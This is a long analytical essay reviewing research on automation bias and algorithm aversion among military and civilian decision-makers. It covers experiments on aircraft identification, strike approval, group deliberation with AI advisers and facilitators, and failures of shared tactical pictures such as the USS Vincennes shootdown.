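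In 2004, Mary Cummings, an engineer, examined automation bias in decision aids that people use under time pressure. She later suggested that one motive for deferring to a machine is to feel less personal guilt if the result is terrible. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe this as moral buffering. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review put more weight on attention. People check an automated system less when other tasks compete for their attention, as they usually do for a watch officer at night.

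Reliable systems seem to make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Occasional failures presumably keep users alert.

Complacency reduces the benefit of better software, but a headquarters can still be safer with it. Suppose a good program gets 10 reports in 1,000 wrong and its complacent users catch 3 of those errors, while a poor program gets 100 in 1,000 wrong and its wary users catch 80. The good program leaves 7 errors on the map and the poor one leaves 20.

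A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. A program with an error rate of 3% will produce 100 correct alerts in a row about one time in twenty, so an officer who has seen such a run can't rule out that rate. If those 100 alerts all came from quiet weeks, he learns little from them about how well the program handles decoys.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Most of the early experiments used small American samples, and few concerned military decisions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They practised on five pictures, with feedback after each, and then had 10 or 7 seconds for each of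 ten test pictures. Some of the features in the test pictures were partly or completely hidden.

After each answer, most participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

People changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. That figure includes both changes that corrected mistakes and changes that introduced them, so it isn't a rate of automation bias. It is also hard to say whether 23% is too high. Participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five (53%) during practice, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone with that record who believes a well-tested program is right 90% of the time should expect it to be right in 89% of their disagreements,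 and should nearly always switch to its answer. The advice was random, so it contradicted people's first answers about half the time. Even if every change was toward the advice, people followed it in at most 46% of those disagreements.

Judging by the information they were given in the survey, the participants relied too little on well-tested advisers. The advice was actually no better than a coin toss, so any reliance on it was too much, but the participants could not have known this.

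Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined people's familiarity with AI, their experience of using it and their answers to a short quiz into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% towards the middle and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as slight aversion among people who know nothing about AI, over-reliance among those who know a little, and a better balance among those who know a lot.

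The curve alone can't show which of these rates is right. A separate analysis better supports the researchers' interpretation. Among people who had done badly during practice, they measured how often changing an answer helped, counting changes from wrong to right against changes from right to wrong. About 50% of changes helped among those who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew most. More knowledge of AI went with better choices about when to switch, at least for people who were poor at the task.

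Skill also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice picture wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score, which is consistent with the rule about deferring. A thoroughly tested human analyst persuaded people more often than a thoroughly tested algorithm, but the algorithm was more persuasive when the advisers were still in training.

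### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. For comparison they took 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The study has several measures of how people responded to advice, and they look contradictory until one sees what each of them counts:

| What the figure counts | Public | Cadets |
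|---|---|---|
| Any change of answer, after advice from AI or a human | 23% | 14% |
| Switching rate used to compare types of advice (the study doesn't explain how this differs from the figure above) | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of easy trials where that advice was wrong (adjusted for skill, age, sex and attitudes to AI) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
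| Answer left unchanged after right AI advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

In the easy trials, people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves. When the machine's advice was wrong in these trials, young members of the public followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. These figures are the most direct measure of errors of commission. The figures of 9.0% and 3.9% are about half as large because they also count the trials in which the advice was right, when nobody could make this mistake.

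The cadets followed wrong advice in only 20 cases, so their true rate of doing so is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues estimate that it is between 4.4% and 12.1%, still below the public's range of 15.0% to 21.3%.

Cadets also switched more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told it was still in training (4.6%). The young public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Both groups switched only slightly more often for an AI adviser than for a human one (6.5% and 6.1% for cadets, 12.1% and 11.1% for the public). Much of what the study measures as automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

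The published figures can't show how often cadets or the public rejected advice that would have helped, so they don't support the study's conclusion that cadets were as averse to algorithms as the public. The study treats the last row of the table as algorithm aversion. Cadets had 516 easy trials with AI advice, and the advice was right in roughly half, or 258. The study counts 229 of these as aversion. But cadets who scored 77% in practice would have answered about 199 of the 258 correctly before they saw any advice, leaving about 59 in which they had a mistake to correct. At least 170 of the 229 responses therefore probably came from cadets whose first answer already matched the advice. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that people may leave an answer unchanged because they are confident in it.

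### Are cadets less biased, or better at aircraft?

The cadets scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the young public. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice, and less to lose by it than cadets who are usually right. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained. The adjustment helps, but five pictures measure skill only roughly. Someone who is right 60% of the time will get all five right about once in thirteen attempts.

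The public was also surveyed in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots became part of ordinary life in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. This is convincing for identifying the aircraft, but less so for how people treated the advice, since by 2025 many students had seen chatbots make up references.

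The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the comparison group was drawn from the public in nine countries. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public group. They were volunteers, 236 of the 529 the course director emailed, and they earned a very small amount of course credit for taking part.

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they knew far more about it than the public. Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helped, though they say they can't prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, goes further than the study did, because nobody compared trained cadets with untrained ones. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A captain in his tenth year, who learned staff work before these tools existed,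 might do better or worse.

### Approving strikes in a replica targeting system

The largest experiment on serving personnel found the opposite of automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with it in two experiments. Participants used information from either the system or human intelligence officers to decide whether to approve strikes.

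In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people, and the gap was widest for strikes that would cause heavy civilian harm. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations, but it had more than eight times as many military participants as the West Point survey and gave them a much more realistic task.

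*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, tested whether decision-makers would defer more to intelligence from AI than to intelligence from analysts. It seems they don't, but this result is a comparison, so they could still defer too much to both. For example, suppose 60 of 100 proposed strikes deserved approval, and officers approved 80 when a person proposed them and 70 when software did. The officers would be averse to AI by this measure, but they would still have wrongly approved at least ten of the software's proposals.

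The same caution applies to the explanations, which, according to the study, reduced aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. In the invented example, an explanation that raised approvals of the software's proposals from 70 to 80 would close the gap but could add ten bad strikes. Whether a smaller gap is an improvement depends on how many of the recommendations were sound.

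Some testimony from the same army describes behaviour much closer to automation bias. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli news outlets, into Lavender, a system that reportedly marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. One intelligence officer told the reporters that he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that being listed in it was not enough to make someone a lawful target. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports of checks lasting seconds. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

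Even if the testimony is accurate, it doesn't prove that the officers trusted the software too much. Checking 37,000 names at twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 500 shifts. An officer with a long list and an order to finish it may approve names quickly while doubting many of them. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that if the rules tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote the rules, though the effect on the person targeted is the same.

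Participants in an experiment also know that someone is watching them. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether the Israeli personnel would have behaved differently if they hadn't been observed. Like anyone who runs such experiments, Shereshevsky and his colleagues can't rule this out.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

In 2024, Dobos and colleagues, working with the Australian Defence Force, tested whether labels on a video would change decisions to shoot. They had 81 trainee officers play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting friendly soldiers. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or with something harmless, such as a camera or a phone. In some clips, a box on the screen named the objects, as image-recognition software would, and some of the names were wrong.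 The trainees could fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes, and note that the briefing had warned everyone that the labels might be mistaken. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the same experiments by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to fairly straightforward situations in which people feel sure of what they see.

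Some of the situations may have been harder to judge. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, the usual choice for such data, the trainees in one set of clearer clips decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he held a camera, so they shot most of the people with cameras. A correct label should have helped here, but the trainees seem to have benefited little from it. That looks more like algorithm aversion than good judgement, although trainees who were watching the stranger and ready to shoot may not have read the label.

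The experiment was also too small to find a modest effect. Its 972 decisions were split across two sets of clips, two levels of picture quality and three kinds of labelling, leaving about 80 for each combination. If wrong labels had led one trainee in ten into an error, the analysis might well have missed it.

### Why the results differ

The studies' results contradict one another less than the words "bias" and "aversion" suggest, because the studies test for bias in different ways. The aircraft surveys count how often people change their minds, the Israeli experiments compare a machine with a human source, and the Australian ones compare labels with no labels. The same officer could follow a wrong algorithm in the first, prefer a human analyst in the second and ignore the labels in the third.

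The studies also differed in what people could see for themselves. The gunner had the stranger on his screen. The cadets had a picture of the aircraft, sometimes with a feature missing, and in the large survey people switched three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. The people approving strikes had only the intelligence in front of them. An officer reading a common operating picture is usually in the same position as the people approving strikes, because he can't look at the bridge himself.

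Doing nothing has different consequences for an officer reading a shared map than for someone asked to approve a strike. Someone who doubts a strike can refuse it, and nobody dies as a result, at least not immediately or visibly. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction, which may be one reason the Israeli participants hesitated most when civilians were at risk. On a shared map, doing nothing leaves the symbol where the software put it. An officer who doubts the symbol has to telephone the brigade, ask for a drone or hold up the briefing. The same reluctance to act that helps prevent a bad strike could therefore leave a wrong symbol on the map.

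None of the recent experiments lasted long enough for complacency to develop. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, and each trainee gunner watched about four minutes of footage. Participants were using an unfamiliar adviser, knew it was being tested, and had no history of correct alerts to make them less vigilant. The older laboratory work would predict the most errors from staff who have used the same software every day for months.

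### Advice and the picture behind it

In all of these recent military experiments, people could tell the advice or labels they were given apart from their own judgement. This was especially clear in the aircraft surveys, where each participant looked at the aircraft, committed to an answer, read that an algorithm disagreed, and was then asked to choose between the two answers.

A common operating picture usually skips these steps. When an operations officer comes on shift, the map already shows the enemy battalion north of the river. He gets his view of its location from the map instead of forming his own. He accepts the symbol by planning around it, without being asked to accept or reject it. If asked that evening, he might honestly say that he had received no advice from the software.

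This removes the protections that the experiments found. Cadets were more cautious when they read that an adviser was still in testing, but a plain symbol has no such description. The Israeli personnel were warier of the machine than of human intelligence officers. In a headquarters, though, a human intelligence officer may recommend a strike after reading a map that software compiled, and the commander will then give the recommendation the extra trust given to humans. Aversion was also strongest where the stakes were obviously high, but the position of a fuel convoy doesn't look like a high-stakes matter, even when the time of an attack depends on it.

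These experiments also didn't measure errors of omission in reading a common operating picture. The West Point survey couldn't, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, because participants who received no advice had no opportunity to change their answers. The Australian clips without labels are a poor substitute, because the stranger was in plain view and the trainee's only task was to watch him. An officer who lets a brigade drive to a broken bridge because no alert appeared has dozens of other things to watch. The 1999 flight simulation is closer to that officer's situation than anything in the recent military studies.

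An experiment on the background picture would be fairly easy to run. Officers would plan a river crossing from a map of 60 symbols, with one symbol wrong and another missing. A log on the next screen would contain the raw reports that reveal both errors. The researchers would tell half of the officers that software had compiled the map and the other half that a human watch team had. They would record who opened the log, who found each error, and how long it took, without asking the officers whether they trusted the map. If 60% of officers found the wrong symbol when they believed people had compiled the map and only 40% found it when they believed software had, about 100 officers in each group would be enough to show the difference reliably. To test for complacency, the researchers would have to let the officers work with an accurate map for several weeks before introducing the errors.

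## Do several people looking at the same picture catch its mistakes?

The experiments on automation bias described so far tested people one at a time, but in a headquarters, twenty officers may be looking at the same map. The few studies that compare groups with individuals give little support to the expectation that at least one officer will notice a wrong symbol.

### Two people and one monitoring aid

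Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. According to her final report to NASA, *Automation*, 144 students flew a simplified flight simulator, 48 of them alone and 96 in crews of two. The pilot used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. A computerised monitoring aid announced most of these events, but failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. The gauges and the map were always right, and Skitka had told the students so.

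Both members of each crew were responsible for watching the gauges and the map. The co-pilot also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio duties.

On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no measurable difference to either figure. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, so a crew would miss about 0.6 of the six. An improvement that large would have been obvious with 48 crews, but an improvement of half an event could have gone undetected.

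The arithmetic problems probably kept the co-pilots from watching closely, but officers in an operations room have other work too. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group. In one experiment, people who had to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

Teaching students about errors of omission and commission beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59 on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. It didn't reduce the number of events they missed. Ordering students to verify every instruction had no reliable effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen.

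A parallel NASA simulation found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no solo pilots for comparison. The automated aid still helped in a companion experiment with students working alone. Those who had it responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, and those without it to 84.

### When the machine breaks the tie

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared 93 individuals with 92 groups. The participants were online workers who had to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They all saw a short profile of each defendant and the prediction of COMPAS, a program that several American states have used for this purpose. The groups discussed each case in a chat window until they agreed. Most of the difference between groups and individuals was in how often they followed the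 program:

| | Individuals | Groups | Groups under a simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the program when it was wrong | 53% | 68% | 65% |
| Followed the program when it was right | 63% | 76% | 77% |

The groups were right 58% of the time and the individuals 55%, a difference that could be chance. The groups followed the program more often, but this helped about as much as it hurt because the program was right in only 57% of the cases in the pool. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had followed it just as readily, groups would have been right in 72% of cases and individuals in 61%. The groups had less excuse for following this program so readily, because they had seen it get three of the eight practice cases wrong.

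The chat logs offer some clues to how the groups came to follow the program. Some discussions opened with the program's prediction, so members started by agreeing or disagreeing with it instead of with one another. Other discussions ended with the prediction, as when one participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

The last column of the table shows the effect this habit alone could have. It assumes that each member judges as the individuals did, that groups of three follow the majority, and that pairs who disagree accept the program's answer. (Chiang and colleagues planned groups of three, but 43 of the 92 had only two members because people dropped out.) The calculated results come close to the observed ones without assuming any other pressure to conform. This doesn't prove that the groups decided this way, and real members' judgements would not be fully independent.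 Under the same rule, pairs would follow wrong advice 78% of the time and groups of three only 54%, so the effect might be much weaker in a larger staff.

Two section chiefs who disagree about a bridge could easily settle the question by looking at the map. But if one of them got his opinion from the map, the same information is counted twice, and his colleague may not know this. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* points out, many people can consult the same AI source privately, so officers may arrive at a meeting with opinions that only look separate.

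Chiang and colleagues found that groups whose members judged cases differently followed the program less than like-minded groups did, but were not more accurate. Differences of opinion made it easier to reject the program's answer, but the members still needed a way to tell when to reject it.

### The War College games

Wilcox and Metcalf describe a military team that also started from a machine's answer. On 18 July 2025, a staff course at the US Army War College played a game set in the area of US Army Pacific. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of their experience in earlier games, the organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset, but the team asked Donovan for solutions as soon as the rules allowed.

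The machine's first recommendation looked sound but ignored limits on the available resources. The players realised this thirty minutes into the game, but one of them immediately answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team was slow to make the necessary changes and nearly lost.

Wilcox and Metcalf call this anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer one hears despite having reason to move away from it. The term fits the player's remark. But the team did find the mistake, and nobody knows whether it would have found a similar one sooner in a human colleague's plan. Officers can also become attached to a colonel's first sketch. Wilcox and Metcalf don't give the team's size or report results from a comparable team without AI.

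The other game took place on 1 July 2025, when officers on the basic course for Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so in this case the recommendation did not keep them from choosing a different response. But the officers did not raise Taiwan, and it was also missing from the model's output. The lead facilitator noticed this and said that students had been leaving Taiwan and the wider region out of their proposals since Taiwan stopped being a popular topic in the news.

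His remark suggests that the model did not cause the omission, since other students had left out Taiwan too, but it did not correct it either. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Wilcox and Metcalf argue that a model working from patterns in earlier text cannot introduce something that nobody has mentioned. One omission is weak evidence for such a general claim, especially as they don't report that anyone asked Donovan what the proposals had left out. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, and a newer model might do better in both games.

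The same two cases could mean that groups are better at correcting a machine's proposal than at noticing what it leaves out. The students could read the aggressive recommendation and object to it, but nothing on the page prompted them to think of Taiwan. Two games are too few to establish this, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". But it is the only evidence in this section from military participants, since the controlled experiments on groups all used civilians.

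### Facts that only one person has

Nobody at the table mentioned Taiwan, but in many meetings one person does have the missing fact and doesn't mention it. Psychologists study this with a hidden profile task, in which a group can find the best option only if members share facts that no one else in the group has. Groups tend to do badly because they spend too much time discussing what everyone already knows.

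In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave such a task to 281 groups of five online workers. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities for a sporting event. Taken together, the facts clearly favoured one city, but every member's own briefing favoured another. GPT-4o facilitated the discussion in 70 of the groups. It had none of the facts, and was there to encourage people to speak and keep track of the arguments.

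The facilitator got people to talk more. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with a facilitator, compared with 39% of the groups without one, and the groups with a facilitator mentioned about three more facts on average, out of a possible 30. But only 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups without a facilitator, a difference that could be due to chance.

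If the groups with the AI facilitator had added up the advantages they mentioned for each city and subtracted the disadvantages, 63% would have chosen the best one. The groups seemed to give more weight to facts about the city that everyone had favoured at the start than to facts about the others. Human facilitators, who were also online workers, did not improve the decisions either.

A later experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), Córdova, Chiang and colleagues asked 138 groups of three to hire one of three candidates. A GPT-5 facilitator, which didn't know who the best candidate was either, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement seemed to come too soon. With the facilitator, 56.5% of groups agreed unanimously on the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The 56.5% figure was the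 same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

Members did share more of what only they knew when the facilitator addressed the whole group. They mentioned an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. With private messages, the average was 1.9, too small an increase to rule out chance.

The newer model may explain some of the difference between the two experiments, but the tasks also differed. In the second, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so no candidate started with the whole group's support. The participants also knew to choose by counting each candidate's "exceptional" ratings. Córdova and colleagues counted only unanimous groups as successes, and groups with a facilitator were considerably more likely to be unanimous, so part of the gain may have come from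 the facilitator's help in reaching agreement.

Officers who share one map are more like the groups choosing a city, because they all start with the same favourite. If the map shows the enemy withdrawing, a scout's report of fresh trenches has to be mentioned and then has to overcome an opinion that everybody in the room already holds. The map also gives the group an answer, which neither facilitator could do.

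Research is mixed on whether AI narrows or widens the range of people's ideas. Córdova and colleagues cite one study in which generative AI made each person's work more creative but made different people's work more alike, and another in which an AI's prompts led a group to brainstorm a wider range of topics. They also cite a field experiment on product ideas in which one professional with AI did about as well as a team, but teams with AI did not do significantly better than teams without it.

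Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found that deliberation improved language models' collective estimates only when the group contained different models. A headquarters whose sections all use the same bot would therefore probably gain little from having the bots discuss the map.

### Rank and the duty to object

Most of these groups consisted of strangers of equal standing. In a headquarters, a captain with evidence that the enemy is not beaten may have to contradict a superior who has just declared that it is, and who writes her performance reports.

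In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) divided 96 people into 24 groups and assigned them ranks, with three "seniors" and one "junior" in each group. In one version, an AI regularly posted arguments against the majority's view. This improved the atmosphere, and participants were more satisfied.

In another version, the junior could also send an objection privately to the AI, which reworded it and posted it as its own. The researchers expected this to protect juniors. Juniors did participate more in the discussion, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. Lee and colleagues warn that relaying objections this way can obscure human dissent or lead others to discount it. A colonel may find it easier to ignore a machine than a captain in the same room. The experiment measured people's feelings and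 participation, so it is weak evidence about whether either version leads to better decisions.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received advice from several AIs at once. When the AIs agreed, people felt pressure to conform, which helped when the advice was right. A single dissenting AI weakened that pressure and encouraged people to reconsider.

In three experiments, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that people who always saw a second opinion beside the AI's advice followed less of the wrong advice but also rejected more of the right advice, whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask a peer, they avoided rejecting more of the right advice in some cases. An officer whose job is to dispute every symbol might therefore do some harm if the map is usually right.

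Telling everyone that they are responsible doesn't seem to be enough. Both members of Skitka's crews were told this. In an experiment with airline-type automated cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make pilots feel accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful.

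Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If a commander asks after a mistake whether anyone had checked the map against the reports, staff could therefore say yes and sincerely believe it, even though nobody had.

### What a full operations room adds

Suppose the map shows a road bridge as destroyed when it is still standing. Twenty people can see the symbol, but only two have any reason to doubt it: a fuel clerk whose trucks crossed the bridge an hour ago and a liaison officer who has spoken to a patrol there. Each has a 60% chance of connecting this knowledge with the symbol, and then a 50% chance of speaking up. Each therefore has a 30% chance of reporting the error, and the chance that at least one of them does is 51%.

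Adding twenty people who know only what is on the map would leave the chance of catching the mistake at 51%. If the chief of staff asked each person directly for anything that conflicted with the map, and this raised the chance of speaking up from 50% to 90%, the overall chance would rise to 79%. These numbers are invented and assume that the two people act independently. They also assume that the others listen, which the groups choosing a city often failed to do.

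The number of people looking at the picture is therefore a poor measure of how well a headquarters is protected against its mistakes. The number who have their own source to check it against matters more. The 101st's section chiefs had such a source when they could compare a machine's draft with the division's original order.

It probably also matters whether people form an opinion before they see the machine's answer. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem first and consult the model afterwards. This is plausible, given how the discussions about defendants began, but none of these group experiments tested it by showing half the groups the AI's answer early and half late. The advice is also easier to follow with a plan than with a map, because a planning team can wait an hour before consulting the model, but officers coming on shift can't go that long without the map.

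A trained staff may do better than these experiments suggest, because its members know their jobs and one another and have more at stake than students, or online workers earning a small bonus. But they are also more tired, more used to the software and more aware of rank, which may make them do worse. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most, so a commander has no good evidence that a full operations room is a safeguard in itself.

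## What have real failures of shared pictures shown?

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's operations room was full at the time. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, exchanges tracks with other ships and displays them on shared screens. Aegis followed programmed rules and used nothing like today's AI. But its tapes recorded the system's data second by second, so investigators could compare the picture with what the crew believed.

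### A climbing airliner, a descending fighter

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the system had measured the aircraft's flight accurately. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that military aircraft also used, stayed inside its air corridor and sent a civilian identification code. It was climbing through about 12,400 feet at 380 knots when the captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending and speeding up towards them. Nearly ten hours later, the ship's report still gave its altitude as 7,800 feet and its speed as 445 knots.

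The crew's belief that the airliner was an F-14 probably began with a stray radio signal. Ships identify aircraft by sending a radio signal that triggers a coded reply from equipment on board. An operator on the Vincennes pointed his reader at the airliner as it took off, but the reader didn't track the aircraft automatically. For almost 90 seconds it stayed pointed at the airfield, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and announced it over the internal circuit.

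Another crew member then mistakenly labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers shared. Those screens could not show altitude in real time, so the officers had to check the figures on their own consoles to see that the aircraft was climbing.

The crew had already marked the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for any track that started in Iran, so Aegis had accurate measurements of the flight but a wrong judgement about whose aircraft it was. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out when he endorsed the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Kahn and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the case as algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer.

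The reports of falling altitude are harder to explain. The captain received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, and he repeated this whenever the circuit was free. The investigators suggested that he had confused range with altitude, or that stress had led him to see what he expected of an attacking fighter. Three others supported him, though Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

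The captain's air-warfare adviser passed these reports on without checking the console in front of him. He told the inquiry, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He meant people he had worked with and thought reliable.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment off the consoles. Reading the aircraft's altitude would still have taken only a few seconds, but someone had to think of doing it. One officer who had seen the aircraft climbing jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label.

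Senior officers disagreed about whether the true altitude would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered warnings. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rogers's conduct supports Crist's view. His adviser urged him to fire at 20 miles, but he held off because the ship had detected no electronic emissions from a fighter. He might well have waited longer if he had heard that the aircraft was climbing.

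The frigate USS Sides, 18 nautical miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew recalled reading the civilian code, concluding that the aircraft was a pilgrimage flight and telling the officer who directed the ship's weapons, but he did not remember being told. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, says that the captain of the Sides also judged it to be an airliner, but didn't say so because he assumed that the Aegis ship had a better picture. The 1988 inquiry records only that he thought it was no threat, partly because of what he knew about the F-14's ability to attack ships. If Cox is right, the captain identified the aircraft correctly but deferred to the mistaken crew of a ship with better radar.

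### Did a change of track number add to the confusion?

Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, while the Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The system matched the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 without alerting anyone. About three minutes later, a British warship joined the data link and reported an American attack aircraft more than 100 miles away under the number 4474.

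Rogers believed that this misled his crew. Dotterway's thesis at the US Navy's postgraduate school, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), gives Rogers's account, based on interviews. In that account, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed in the number, and the console showed the American aircraft, which was descending at 459 knots. Cox presents this as fact, but Roberts and Dotterway (1995), in *The Vincennes Incident*, call the mix-up "one possible explanation".

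The tapes support part of the story. They show that someone at a fire-control console looked at track 4474 for five seconds, when it showed 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots in the logged data, yet two crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots. Those figures are hard to explain from the airliner's track, but they closely match the other aircraft's speed.

The timing is less favourable to Rogers. The five-second look happened between 06:52 and 06:53, and the number 4474 dropped out of the system forty seconds later, so no later than about 06:53:45. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the altitudes that reached the captain were correct until about that moment. Anyone who typed 4474 during the last twenty seconds before he turned the key would have found no aircraft under that number. The mix-up could explain why some of the crew recalled a descent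 earlier, when the aircraft was 20 to 25 miles away, but it can't easily explain the repeated reports at the end.

Dotterway plotted the logged data and concluded that they supported Rogers. Her graphs confirm that the 4474 reading belongs to a different aircraft, which its range of 110 miles had already shown. They can't show that the operator passed on what he saw, or that Rogers heard it. The official finding that no track crossover occurred doesn't settle the question either, because the investigators meant only that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. An operator could still have looked up the airliner under its old number. The number did change, and somebody did look at the wrong aircraft, but nobody has proved that this affected the decision to fire.

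### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Rogers's crew made too little use of their system's measurements, but American Patriot crews in the 2003 Iraq war appear to have left too much to their system. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In separate incidents that March and April, Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down a British fighter and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. A Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot responded by bombing a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

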